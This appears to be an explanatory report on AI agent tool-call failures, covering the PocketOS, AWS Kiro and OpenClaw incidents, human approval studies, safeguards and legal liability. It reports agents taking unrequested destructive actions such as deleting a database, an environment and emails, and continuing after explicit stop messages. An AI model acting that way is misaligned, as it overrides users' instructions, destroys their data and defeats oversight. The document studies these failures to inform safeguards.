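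Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), which quotes Crane's April 27 announcement. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable, and that the company also keeps disaster backups at another site. Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy Railway used.

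### Dividing the causes

The error began with the model. Nobody had asked it to delete anything or given it that key for the job. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. It also said it had broken a rule against destructive commands, but the rule it quoted covers Git commands, not the deletion of a Railway volume. The lack of an applicable rule did not authorise the deletion.

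Cursor's responsibility is harder to judge. Crane quotes Cursor documentation that describes guardrails that can stop commands from destroying live systems, and they didn't stop this one. But Crane doesn't say whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands. If PocketOS had turned those requests off, it bears some of the responsibility that would otherwise be Cursor's.

The error became a crisis because Railway erased the volume immediately. Railway waited 48 hours before erasing a volume that a customer had deleted by hand in its dashboard, but applied no delay when a program requested the deletion. Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have left ample time to cancel. Railway has since extended the delay to requests from programs and to the deletion of backups.

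PocketOS, the customer, had left a powerful key in a file the agent could read, and had no recent backup outside Railway. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, writes that the agent had been allowed access to live systems. In Crane's account, the agent got that access by using a key meant for something else. PocketOS's mistake was leaving the key where the agent could read it, which is easier to do and harder to notice than deciding to give an agent full access.

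Crane and Railway disagree about whether a safer key was available. Crane writes that every Railway key has full powers. Abdelwahab replies that customers can limit a key to one workspace, project or environment, but admits that Railway's process for creating keys didn't make this choice obvious. These limits restrict where a key works, but Crane needed a key that could only change domains. Abdelwahab describes no such key, apart from a login system for outside apps. A key made to manage the live system's domains might therefore still have been able to delete that system's data.

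### Kiro and the engineer's permissions

In the PocketOS case, the agent found a key that granted too much access. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, an agent had an engineer's permissions.

Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that in mid-December 2025, engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers use to see what they spend on cloud services (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, February 2026). Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system went down for 13 hours. Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as extensions of their operators and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval for the changes, though they normally would.

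Amazon responded with a post titled *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*, in which it blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The misconfiguration was in the engineer's role, meaning the set of permissions attached to the account. Amazon argued the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The disruption affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and no customers contacted Amazon about it.

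These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. Amazon called the interruption brief but didn't dispute that it lasted 13 hours or that Kiro made the change. Amazon explained why nothing blocked the deletion, while the newspaper's sources also described how it came about. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand. But an ordinary tool deletes an environment when someone tells it to, while Kiro reportedly chose deletion as a way to solve a problem. The permissions made the deletion possible but don't explain why Kiro chose it. An engineer might have chosen the same fix, and Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, though it gave no figures.

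It is also unclear why Kiro's own confirmation step did not prevent the deletion. Amazon told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action unless the user changes the setting. Someone must therefore have approved the deletion, approved something broader, or switched the requests off. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which makes it more likely that the requests were switched off.

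The newspaper also reported an earlier outage involving another Amazon tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". But the day before, the Financial Times had quoted Amazon as saying that "both instances" were user error and that the second had not affected a service used by customers. The denial may mean only that the second incident had no effect outside the company. Fortune (2026) later reported that an internal Amazon document had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", until someone removed the reference. Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI didn't cause it. The document suggests that some people at Amazon saw a pattern, but it isn't evidence of what caused the December disruption.

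Amazon now requires peer review before anyone gets access to live systems. The Stack pointed out that the company hadn't said who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access for an agent. If the engineer who runs an agent can also approve its work, the review doesn't add a second person's judgement.

### OpenClaw and the stop messages

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director at Meta who works on AI alignment, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. According to her posts, reproduced in Willison (2026), she asked the agent to check the inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete", and told it not to act until she said so. The agent began deleting messages anyway.

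From her phone, Yue asked the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, including one labelled as a "nuclear option" for everything older than February 15 that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. Yue ran to her Mac mini, the computer running the agent, and shut down the agent's processes.

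The inbox was so large that the software condensed the conversation and lost Yue's instruction to wait. She had tested the agent for some time on a small practice inbox, where it behaved well, but that test couldn't have revealed this fault because a small inbox doesn't fill the model's context window. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026) reports that she called it a "rookie mistake", which seems harsh.

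It is less clear why the stop messages failed. The program may not have passed them to the model while commands were running, or the model may have received them and carried on. In either case, the messages depended on the same model that was deleting the mail, while shutting down the processes did not.

Wang and colleagues write that more than 200 emails were "irreversibly deleted". "Irreversibly" may be too strong, because the command visible in Yue's screenshot refers to putting mail in the trash, where Gmail normally keeps it for 30 days. When Yue confronted the agent, it replied that it had broken her instruction and that this "won't happen again", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026). That assurance was also only text in a conversation, so the software could condense it away in the same way.

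Others besides Yue have failed to stop an agent. Wang and colleagues describe an incident-management bot at an Australian telecommunications company that kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake while staff tried to halt it. Crane's post cites a Cursor user who typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" in December 2025. The agent acknowledged the order and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed this to a bug in the mode that should have prevented the agent from acting, so limits built into software can also fail. Engineers can find and fix such a bug, but they can't guarantee that a model will follow an instruction.

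Even a perfect stop button only helps if someone presses it in time. Yue had several minutes and saved part of her inbox. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, which was too fast for anyone to stop it.

### How an approval can fail

An approval comes before the action, so it doesn't depend on anyone's reaction time. Wang and colleagues identify four ways it can still fail, one of which is that the agent skips it. Yue had in effect set up an approval step by telling OpenClaw to wait, but the agent skipped it because it existed only as an instruction.

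The approval step can also be missing where it is needed. Railway protected deletions made in its dashboard, but not the same deletions when a program requested them. Reviewers therefore have to check every route to an action, including older, rarely used ones.

An agent can inherit an approval from the person it works for. AWS normally requires two people to approve a change to a live system, but Kiro acted with the engineer's permissions, and Wang and colleagues conclude that this let it bypass the second approval. A separate account for the agent, with fewer permissions than the engineer's, would have avoided this. ICAEW similarly recommends giving agents their own access controls and splitting sensitive duties, as companies do with employees.

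Finally, a person can approve without paying attention, which Wang and colleagues call a rubber stamp. It is the only one of the four failures for which researchers have published detailed figures.

### How often people say yes

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier figure was 93%. Most requests are harmless and a careful user would approve them too, so a high rate doesn't prove carelessness. Judging that requires knowing how users respond to harmful requests.

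In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the request on the screen changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

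The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users and may have paid less attention. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing most of these requests with an automated check. Still, low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline over the session, since the stakes were the same throughout.

Software developers describe themselves in more flattering terms. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 practitioners about permission requests, letting them choose more than one answer. While 47.7% reported reading requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect that the true share is higher. Most respondents (76.6%) reported taking more care when the agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

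People who don't write software also approve a lot of agent actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to approve every action let through 40% of the seven. About a third let the agent buy a $25 airport lounge pass, and slightly more let it buy $12 travel insurance or permanently delete an old work timesheet. Some probably thought these were good ideas, which would also explain why 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. When a user understands an unrequested action and approves it, the action is no longer clearly an error. Users are less likely to have thought deleting the timesheet was a good idea, because none of the day's tasks called for it.

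In a second group, a model screened the actions and showed users only the ones it flagged for review. It flagged all seven unrequested actions, but users still approved 46% of them.

A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This reduced the average number of approval requests from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked fewer unrequested actions than the people who were asked to approve each action. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that reached them. The experiment can't show why, but writing the rules may have made them feel that they had already dealt with the danger.

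Uninformative permission requests make the problem worse. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most requests show a raw command on a single line, and some contain only the question "Allow this action?" In Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports, requests with too little information contributed to 31 cases. Automatic approval contributed to 80, mostly because users had turned the requests off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions now begin with permission requests disabled.

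Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Many of the plan rejections are presumably about taste or design, but they show that users read plans and form a view. Reviewing one plan may therefore protect a user better than approving fifty permission requests.

Anthropic's solution is an automated reviewer, a separate classifier that checks each tool call and blocks those it classifies as destructive or irreversible. It caught 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with the testers. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't clearly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. Users chose which mode to use, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Anthropic still advises people to review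 high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Which safeguards would have worked

The table compares four other safeguards by whether they would have prevented the harm in each case.

| Safeguard | PocketOS | AWS and Kiro | OpenClaw | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Yes, if the key had covered only domains | Yes, if the role could not delete the environment | Yes, with read-only access to mail | Someone has to set them up and widen them for new tasks |
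| Spending cap | No | No | No | Larger purchases need a person |
| Delayed deletion | Yes for the data, possibly not for the interruption | Probably not, though recovery might have been faster | Yes, if the mail was only in the trash | Unwanted data stays in storage |
| Preview of changes | Yes, if Railway had required one for every request | Probably, if a second person had read it | Yes, if the mail service had enforced it | The agent has to wait for a reader |

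Narrow permissions would have prevented the most harm. Yue only wanted suggestions, so an agent that could read mail but not change it would have been enough. Narrow permissions would have restricted Kiro's work more, because an agent that repairs live systems needs to change them, and it's hard to say in advance which changes a repair will require. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar problem with sandboxes, which are safe but need configuring for each new ability. Users who get tired of that tend to grant too much, and 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission checks or prompts for shell commands.

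A spending cap would not have helped in these three cases, because none of the agents was buying anything. It is useful against a mistake like Lobstar Wilde's transfer, where the amount was the error, but less useful against small unwanted purchases. A $20 cap would have stopped Operator's egg order, but not an equally unauthorised one for $5.99. A cap on each order also doesn't limit total spending, since an agent can place many small orders. A cap set just above what the agent normally needs to spend makes the agent only slightly less useful.

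Delayed deletion hardly affects the agent, which can carry on working as if the data were gone. The company pays for storage a little longer, and has to make exceptions for data that it must erase promptly, such as a leaked password. The delay helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. Crane noticed almost immediately, but an old folder of photographs might be gone for months before anyone noticed. A delay also does little for a service that stops working when its data disappears, even if the data is safe. AWS's customers lost 13 hours of access in December, and the reports mention no lost data.

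A preview shows the user proposed changes before they take effect. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, danniel-porto (2026), a Railway customer, describes asking Railway's own agent in May 2026 why a database had crashed. The agent suspected a damaged volume and proposed to delete it and create a new one. The customer, who had no backup, didn't realise that this was a preview and thought the data was gone. Railway's support bot replied that both changes were marked "Discarded" and had never taken effect.

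In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, another customer reported that the same agent had deleted a disk with about 400 MB of backups after being asked about a connection error. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's agent submits all destructive changes for review. If so, the customer either approved the deletion or also mistook a proposal for a finished change. The thread is marked as solved but contains no explanation.

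Previews can also reduce the number of interruptions. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that holds an agent's changes apart from the real files until the user accepts them. The agent can inspect the effects of each command and undo its own mistakes. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, as often as without YoloFS, and users had to answer fewer requests. This is much better than a request before every command, which means a user can't start a large task "and walk away", as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* puts it.

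YoloFS protects only files on the user's computer. PocketOS's database, the AWS environment and Yue's mail were on other companies' servers, so those companies would have had to build the preview into their own services and apply it to every route an agent can use to make a change. Railway already offered previews in April 2026, but the agent's request went through an older route that didn't use them.

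## Who bears the loss

The person who first loses money from an erroneous tool call may not be the one the law holds liable, and a person with a good legal claim may not be able to collect. Moffatt, for instance, bore the loss until a tribunal held Air Canada liable. The position is also different for a buyer whose agent spends too much, a seller whose agent charges too little, and a bystander who never dealt with the agent.

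### A buyer whose agent overspends

When an agent places a mistaken order, the buyer loses the money as soon as the shop charges the card. A shop that received a valid order from a logged-in account and delivered the goods has done nothing wrong, and can usually keep the money. Desai and Riedl (2026) explain in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that the law makes it hard for principals to back out because nobody could safely deal with an agent if principals could keep its good bargains and disown the bad ones. A contract therefore binds the principal if the agent had authority or reasonably appeared to have it.

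The company that supplies the agent is a more natural target for a claim, since its software made the mistake. But Desai and Riedl expect suppliers' terms of service to disclaim any promise that the agent will work perfectly, as other software terms do. Many buyers will instead seek a refund from their bank or card company.

Two sets of US federal rules limit what a consumer can lose to an unauthorised payment:

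| | Credit cards (Regulation Z) | Debit cards and electronic bank transfers (Regulation E) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as unauthorised | Another person used the card without actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder got no benefit | Another person made the transfer without actual authority, and the customer got no benefit |
| The most the customer can lose | $50 | $50 or $500 after a loss or theft, depending on how quickly the customer reports it, with no limit on later transfers if the customer ignores a statement for more than 60 days |
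| If the customer gave someone access and that person overspent | The customer pays, until they tell the card issuer that the person no longer has permission | The customer pays, until they tell the bank the same |

The last row matters most for AI agents. The official commentary on both rules describes a relative or co-worker who borrows a card and spends more than agreed. The bank can't know what the customer and the borrower agreed, so the customer bears the risk of lending the card to the wrong person.

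Operator's egg order shows how far these rules can depart from agency law. Fowler had not authorised a purchase, but he had logged Operator in to Instacart, which may have given it apparent authority, and he benefited from the charge by receiving a dozen eggs. Either fact could defeat a claim of unauthorised use. He might have done better under a different part of Regulation Z, which treats a charge for goods the buyer did not accept as a billing error. The buyer has 60 days from the statement to dispute the charge in writing, and has a stronger case if they refused the delivery than if they used the goods.

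### Is the agent a "person"?

Both rules assume that a person made the payment. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, which can include the company that runs an agent but not the agent itself. Evotek's *When AI Shopping Bots Go Rogue* rightly calls this a grey area, but the two most obvious readings both favour the bank. If the agent is only a tool, the customer made the payment. If the customer gave access to the company behind the agent, the customer is responsible for its overspending until they tell the bank to stop it.

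The customer's best argument covers a narrower case, in which the customer gave the agent only a shop password and the shop had a debit card on file. The company behind the agent then arguably made the payment without authority, and the customer never gave it an "access device", meaning a card, code or other means of reaching the bank account. If the customer also got no benefit, the payment would be unauthorised. The bank would reply that a password that unlocks a saved card is a means of reaching the account.

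Specialists disagree about whether banks are liable for agents' mistakes. The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that banks may have to cover losses from these mistakes, because Regulation E makes them liable for certain "errors", including incorrect transfers as well as unauthorised ones. An opinion piece, American Banker's *AI agents are going to test the limits of bank compliance*, suggests that banks may not be liable for the errors of an agent the customer authorised. The second view seems closer to the rule. An incorrect transfer most naturally means one in which the bank didn't follow its instructions, and a bank that sends $200 because an agent mistakenly typed 200 has followed them.

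Mike Lozanoff, who runs merchant services at JPMorgan Chase, said in an interview reported in TSG's *Agentic AI Raises Liability Issues* that it was uncertain who would have to correct the mistake if an agent bought something nobody had asked for. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect the question to end up in court.

### The banks' new terms

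Several US banks have tried to settle by contract who bears the loss. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, reports that since November 24, 2026, Wells Fargo's customers have been responsible for what outside AI agents do in their accounts, including the agents' mistakes. The bank's notice, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), describes the new wording on AI tools as something the bank has "clarified". Citibank went further, according to 송 (2026), in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*, and now treats everything an outside agent does as the customer's own act, even if someone has hacked the agent. 송 also lists JPMorgan, Bank of America, PNC and Citizens among the banks that have changed their terms.

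These terms may matter less in court than they appear to. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the statute behind Regulation E, forbids agreements that waive a consumer's rights under it, so a bank could not use its terms to avoid refunding an agent's payment that a court found unauthorised. If the payment was authorised, the customer would be liable even without the terms. Citibank's rule on hacking looks the most vulnerable, because a payment by a thief with stolen login details is the standard example of an unauthorised transfer. The terms will still shape what customer service tells people who complain, and many of those people will not sue over a few hundred dollars.

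California is examining whether the banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers (PYMNTS, *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers*, 2026). The Act protects only consumers, so a small business whose agent pays the wrong supplier has to rely on its contract and less protective rules.

Two months before Wells Fargo's change took effect, six banks (NatWest, Bank of America, ING, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB) warned that shopping agents were advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protections, according to The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). The banks wrote that customers fear an agent might buy the wrong thing or spend too much, and "are not sure whether they will be protected". The banks also worried about agents that type a customer's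 card details straight into websites or steer the customer towards payment methods with weaker protection.

They proposed that companies should have to disclose when an agent is involved in a transaction, explain how it makes decisions and safeguard customers' data. None of these proposals, as reported, would decide who pays for a wrong purchase. Bank of America signed the warning and also changed its terms, which gives its customers a clearer answer about who pays, though not the one they wanted. Pizzolato (2026), in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?*, notes that financial technology and payment companies were already pressing ahead.

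Companies have not agreed on who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake. The trading app Robinhood gives agents a separate account with hard spending limits and a one-tap shutoff, but under its terms, as quoted by XOOMAR, the user takes on "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent". American Express committed in April 2026 to cover purchases made by agents. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* identifies it as the only credit card provider that protects customers against an agent's incorrect purchases.

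### Proving what the customer asked for

A bank that wanted to refund only genuine mistakes would struggle to identify them. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* explains that an agent using the customer's phone, internet address and login looks to the bank like the customer. A bank may also see what an agent spent but not what the shopper had allowed, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

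*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one. The shop can show that the order came through the user's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records are accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task. The instruction not to buy never left the provider's system, and the shop may have accepted the order because the user had given the agent general access to the account weeks earlier.

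Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025 as a common format for payments by agents, is an attempt to close this gap. In its first version, the records are digitally signed "mandates". One sets out what the user wants and any limits, such as a maximum price. Another lists the exact items and total the user has approved. A third shows the card network and the bank that an agent was involved. The signatures let each company check who issued a record and whether anyone has altered it since.

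Such records would have helped the simulated airline customer who agreed to pay $69 for an upgrade and was charged $209, because a signed approval for $69 would have been clear evidence against the higher charge. But AP2 would not have determined whether the customer, the airline or the agent's supplier should pay the difference. Luitel notes that the protocol does not assign losses, and doesn't specify how long companies must keep the evidence or how anyone can retrieve it.

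Luitel goes further and proposes that the agent's provider turn the user's request into rules that other systems can enforce, such as "no purchase", which the user would then approve. Every request made for the task would carry its reference number, and the shop would check the rules before taking payment. This would have stopped the shirt order instead of only documenting it. It would also add another approval screen, and the user could approve a badly translated rule as carelessly as any other request.

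No US law requires this yet. The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents of this kind to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would not expressly require records that link up across the provider, the shop and the payment service. NIST, the US standards agency, plans to start with agents that work inside organisations and turn to consumers' shopping agents later.

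### A seller whose agent undercharges

If a seller's agent charges too little, the seller bears the loss first, and usually can't get out of the contract just because no employee saw it. Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. It lets two computer programs form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. It also lets a program form a contract with a human customer. New York has its own statute. A federal law has a similar rule for contracts that cross state lines, provided the program's action is legally attributable to the company.

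The seller's main way to escape the contract is the doctrine of mistake. An American court can cancel a contract if one side was mistaken about something basic, the mistake made a large difference, and either the other side knew or had reason to know of it or enforcing the deal would be grossly unfair. A customer who sees a $2,000 business-class seat on sale for $20 probably has reason to know that the price is a mistake. The mistake is less obvious when the agent adds a $50 bag for free, because airlines sometimes waive bag fees.

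If Claudius entered a price of $8 instead of $80, the shop could argue mistake. But courts don't undo a sale just because the seller made a bad bargain, such as when Claudius agrees to sell a tungsten cube below cost because a customer asked nicely. Even when there was a mistake, the seller may lose because it took the risk of one. A company that lets an agent set prices, knowing that such agents make errors, has arguably accepted the risk of some of them.

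In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal decided whose knowledge counts when both sides of a trade use software. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded through a program. In April 2017, a fault in Quoine's system cut it off from outside market prices. Its software then wrongly closed other customers' positions by buying ether, a cryptocurrency, from B2C2's program at about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether worth about 12 bitcoin. B2C2's programmer had set 10 bitcoin as a fallback price for when there were too few orders to calculate a better one. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

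Quoine argued that nobody would knowingly have agreed to such a price. The judges held, by four to one, that the trades were valid and that Quoine had broken its contract by reversing them. The programs had no beliefs and had done what they were programmed to do, so the majority asked what B2C2's programmer had known and intended. It found that he had not set the price to exploit someone else's mistake. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have ruled for Quoine. His test was whether an honest and reasonable trader, on learning of the trades, would have seen at once that there had been a fundamental error.

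The majority's test is hard to apply to a language model, because the developer who trained it and the company that deployed it may never have thought about the price in question. Mance's test avoids this difficulty. The problem mostly disappears when the buyer is human, since a court can ask what the buyer knew.

A company can generally reclaim money it paid by mistake, unless the recipient has spent it in good faith in a way that would make repayment unfair. The airline that refunded $200 instead of $100 would therefore have a decent claim to the extra $100.

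Recovering a small loss from customers probably wouldn't be worth the expense. Suppose an airline spends $30 in staff time to chase a $50 bag fee, and half the customers pay. It recovers an average of $25 per attempt, for a net loss of $5, and also annoys customers. Desai and Riedl mention a New York Times profile of a business owner who used AI for customer service and honoured the prices the AI had wrongly quoted. Absorbing a small error is often the cheapest option, so the seller may bear the loss even when the law would let it recover the money.

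### A bystander

In Wang and colleagues' review, a member lost a waitlist place to someone else's agent. Unlike a buyer or seller, the member had not chosen to do business with anyone, and might never have learned what caused the loss.

Finding someone liable would be difficult. The member had no contract with the agent's user or developer. An employer is usually liable for an employee's carelessness at work, but an AI agent is not an employee. The member would have to show that the user or developer had been careless, perhaps by letting the agent change other people's bookings. Even then, courts in the US and other common-law countries rarely award damages for purely financial harm that one stranger carelessly causes another. Moffatt did not face this obstacle, because the airline owed its own customer a duty of care.

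The value of the lost place is also hard to estimate. If the member had a 20% chance of getting a $50 session, the expected value was $10, far less than the cost of a lawsuit. Only the booking service can realistically provide a remedy. It has a relationship with the member, it may have a record of the old waitlist, and its staff might restore the place by hand even though the agent couldn't.

People further down a chain of contracts are better off. The drivers who found no record of their bookings after the PocketOS deletion had contracts with the car rental companies, which had contracts with PocketOS, which had one with Railway. Each could claim from the next, but business contracts often cap such claims, so a company partway up the chain may have to bear part of a large loss.

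### Blaming the AI

A California statute, AB 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. It has been in force since January 1, 2026, and covers everyone from the company that trained the model to the person who ran the agent.

AB 316 removes a defense but does not create a new claim. The injured person still has to prove everything the claim normally requires, and the law would not help the waitlisted member show that anyone owed them a duty. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly to blame. In a case like PocketOS, Cursor, Railway, PocketOS and the model's developer could therefore still blame one another, but none could defend itself by arguing that the software acted on its own.

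The EU's new Product Liability Directive changes the law more, but for fewer people. It applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Under the Directive's recitals, which explain its aims, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A court can presume a defect in some circumstances if the case is too technical for the injured person to prove. A manufacturer cannot use its terms of service to exclude this liability.

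The Directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction of data that people don't use for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial loss, so it would not help a shopper with overpriced eggs, an airline that refunded too much, or the member who lost a place on a waitlist. Companies such as PocketOS can't claim under it at all. Tassos's wiped drive is the closest match among the known cases, but the Directive would cover only the private files, and only if the product was released after the cut-off date. Someone who can restore the files from a backup at no cost may have no loss to claim. A companion proposal would have made it easier to prove that a company's carelessness with AI caused a loss, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

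### Are the existing remedies enough?

Desai and Riedl think that ordinary commerce can already handle most erroneous purchases. People have long bought from distant strangers, and shops, banks and marketplaces have built protections that don't depend on whether the buyer is human. In one example, Marla asks an agent for the best record player under $500. It finds one for $399 and asks her before buying. If she has set an alert for payments above $250, her bank tells her about the purchase and she can try to stop it. If she misses the alert, she can dispute the payment through a chargeback, in which the card company takes the money back from the seller.

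In their second, more extreme example, Marla asks another agent for sources on an obscure theory and forgets to set a price limit. The agent tries to buy a rare book for $24 million, a price that two sellers' algorithms have reached by reacting to each other. (A book about flies was priced this way on Amazon in 2011.) The card company declines the payment because it exceeds Marla's credit limit, and the agent reports the failure.

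Desai and Riedl also argue that nobody in the chain wants wrong purchases. If an agent causes too many returns and chargebacks, shops and banks can refuse to deal with it, and its maker will lose business. This gives the maker a reason to fix errors even if no court orders it to.

The best reply is that these protections address other problems. A credit limit blocks the purchase of a $24 million book but not of a $31 carton of eggs. Chargebacks mainly cover stolen cards and sellers who fail to deliver what they promised. In Luitel's example, the card was not stolen and the seller delivered the shirt. The buyer's complaint is about an instruction that neither the seller nor the card company saw.

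The commercial incentive is also weaker than it looks, because it depends on errors leading to returns and disputes that someone can count. Few people will dispute a $3 priority fee, and shoppers can't complain about a poor choice they haven't noticed. If banks reject disputes because their terms make the customer responsible, fewer customers will file them, and the maker will face less pressure. Sellers pay for many of the returns that do happen, although they didn't make the mistake.

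Desai and Riedl are still mostly right about ordinary goods, because a buyer can return an unwanted shirt without proving what anyone told the agent. Their argument is much weaker for a non-refundable ticket or a bank transfer to the wrong person, where the buyer has nothing to return and must rely on evidence the current system doesn't reliably keep. It doesn't help the member who lost a place on a waitlist, because a bystander has no purchase to return or payment to dispute.

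## What incident counts and tests say about frequency

A bank deciding whether to refund mistakes made by agents would want to know what fraction of their tool calls go wrong. It can't calculate that from public incident records, because they list failures but not the far larger number of calls that went well.

### Counts and rates

The number of incidents in a public record depends on three things:

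```
recorded incidents = tool calls × share that go wrong × share of those that become public
```

Suppose agents make a billion tool calls and the record contains 100 incidents. That count could arise if one call in 10,000 went wrong and one error in 1,000 became public, or if one call in a million went wrong and one error in ten became public. The error rate is a hundred times higher in the first case. A rising count is also ambiguous, since it could mean worse agents, more use or more interest from journalists.

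*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) gives the same warning about its own catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed events. It compares the catalogue to NASA's voluntary reporting system for aviation safety, whose reports cannot show how often something happens. More than half of the records (285) are vulnerabilities or demonstrations by researchers, and only five of those caused real harm. Another 92 are failures with no attacker, of which 87 caused real harm. But many of the 92 involved other kinds of machine or a person acting on an AI system's output, and a generative AI system itself acted in only 38.

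### How Wang and colleagues counted 695 incidents

Wang and colleagues started with 3,754 records, 2,249 from the AIAAIC repository and 1,505 from the AI Incident Database. They searched these for the names of 98 agent products, the tag "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 records. They read the sources and excluded 255 records, mostly because the system wasn't an agent or the harm didn't arise in its interactions with people.

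The researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records the search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the review. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents in all, a third as many as it found.

The researchers sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, and one incident could count under several. They also coded the system's autonomy as low if a person was involved in each of its contributions, and high if it took the lead while people delegated, approved or watched. Two researchers coded 139 incidents separately to test the method. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, their agreement was 0.95 for autonomy and ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 for the kinds of failure.

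The system overstepped the request in 170 of 453 low-autonomy incidents (37.5%) and 91 of 242 high-autonomy incidents (37.6%). Comparing the raw counts would be misleading because there were nearly twice as many low-autonomy incidents.

| Kind of failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| The system overstepped the request | 170 (37.5%) | 91 (37.6%) |
| Nobody noticed the error before it had further effects | 114 (25.2%) | 38 (15.7%) |
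| People had no time to intervene | 6 (1.3%) | 54 (22.3%) |
| People had no effective way to repair the harm | 22 (4.9%) | 20 (8.3%) |

These are shares of recorded incidents, so the 22.3% does not measure how often agents' tasks go wrong too fast for anyone to react. Wang and colleagues warn that their counts describe "the reported record rather than prevalence in deployment", and they draw no conclusions from differences in size. The high-autonomy cases also come mostly from later years, so the comparison is partly between older and newer systems.

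The difference in time to intervene is still plausible, given cases such as the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds. The difference in repair is much weaker evidence because it rests on 42 incidents and could easily reflect which stories journalists chose to cover.

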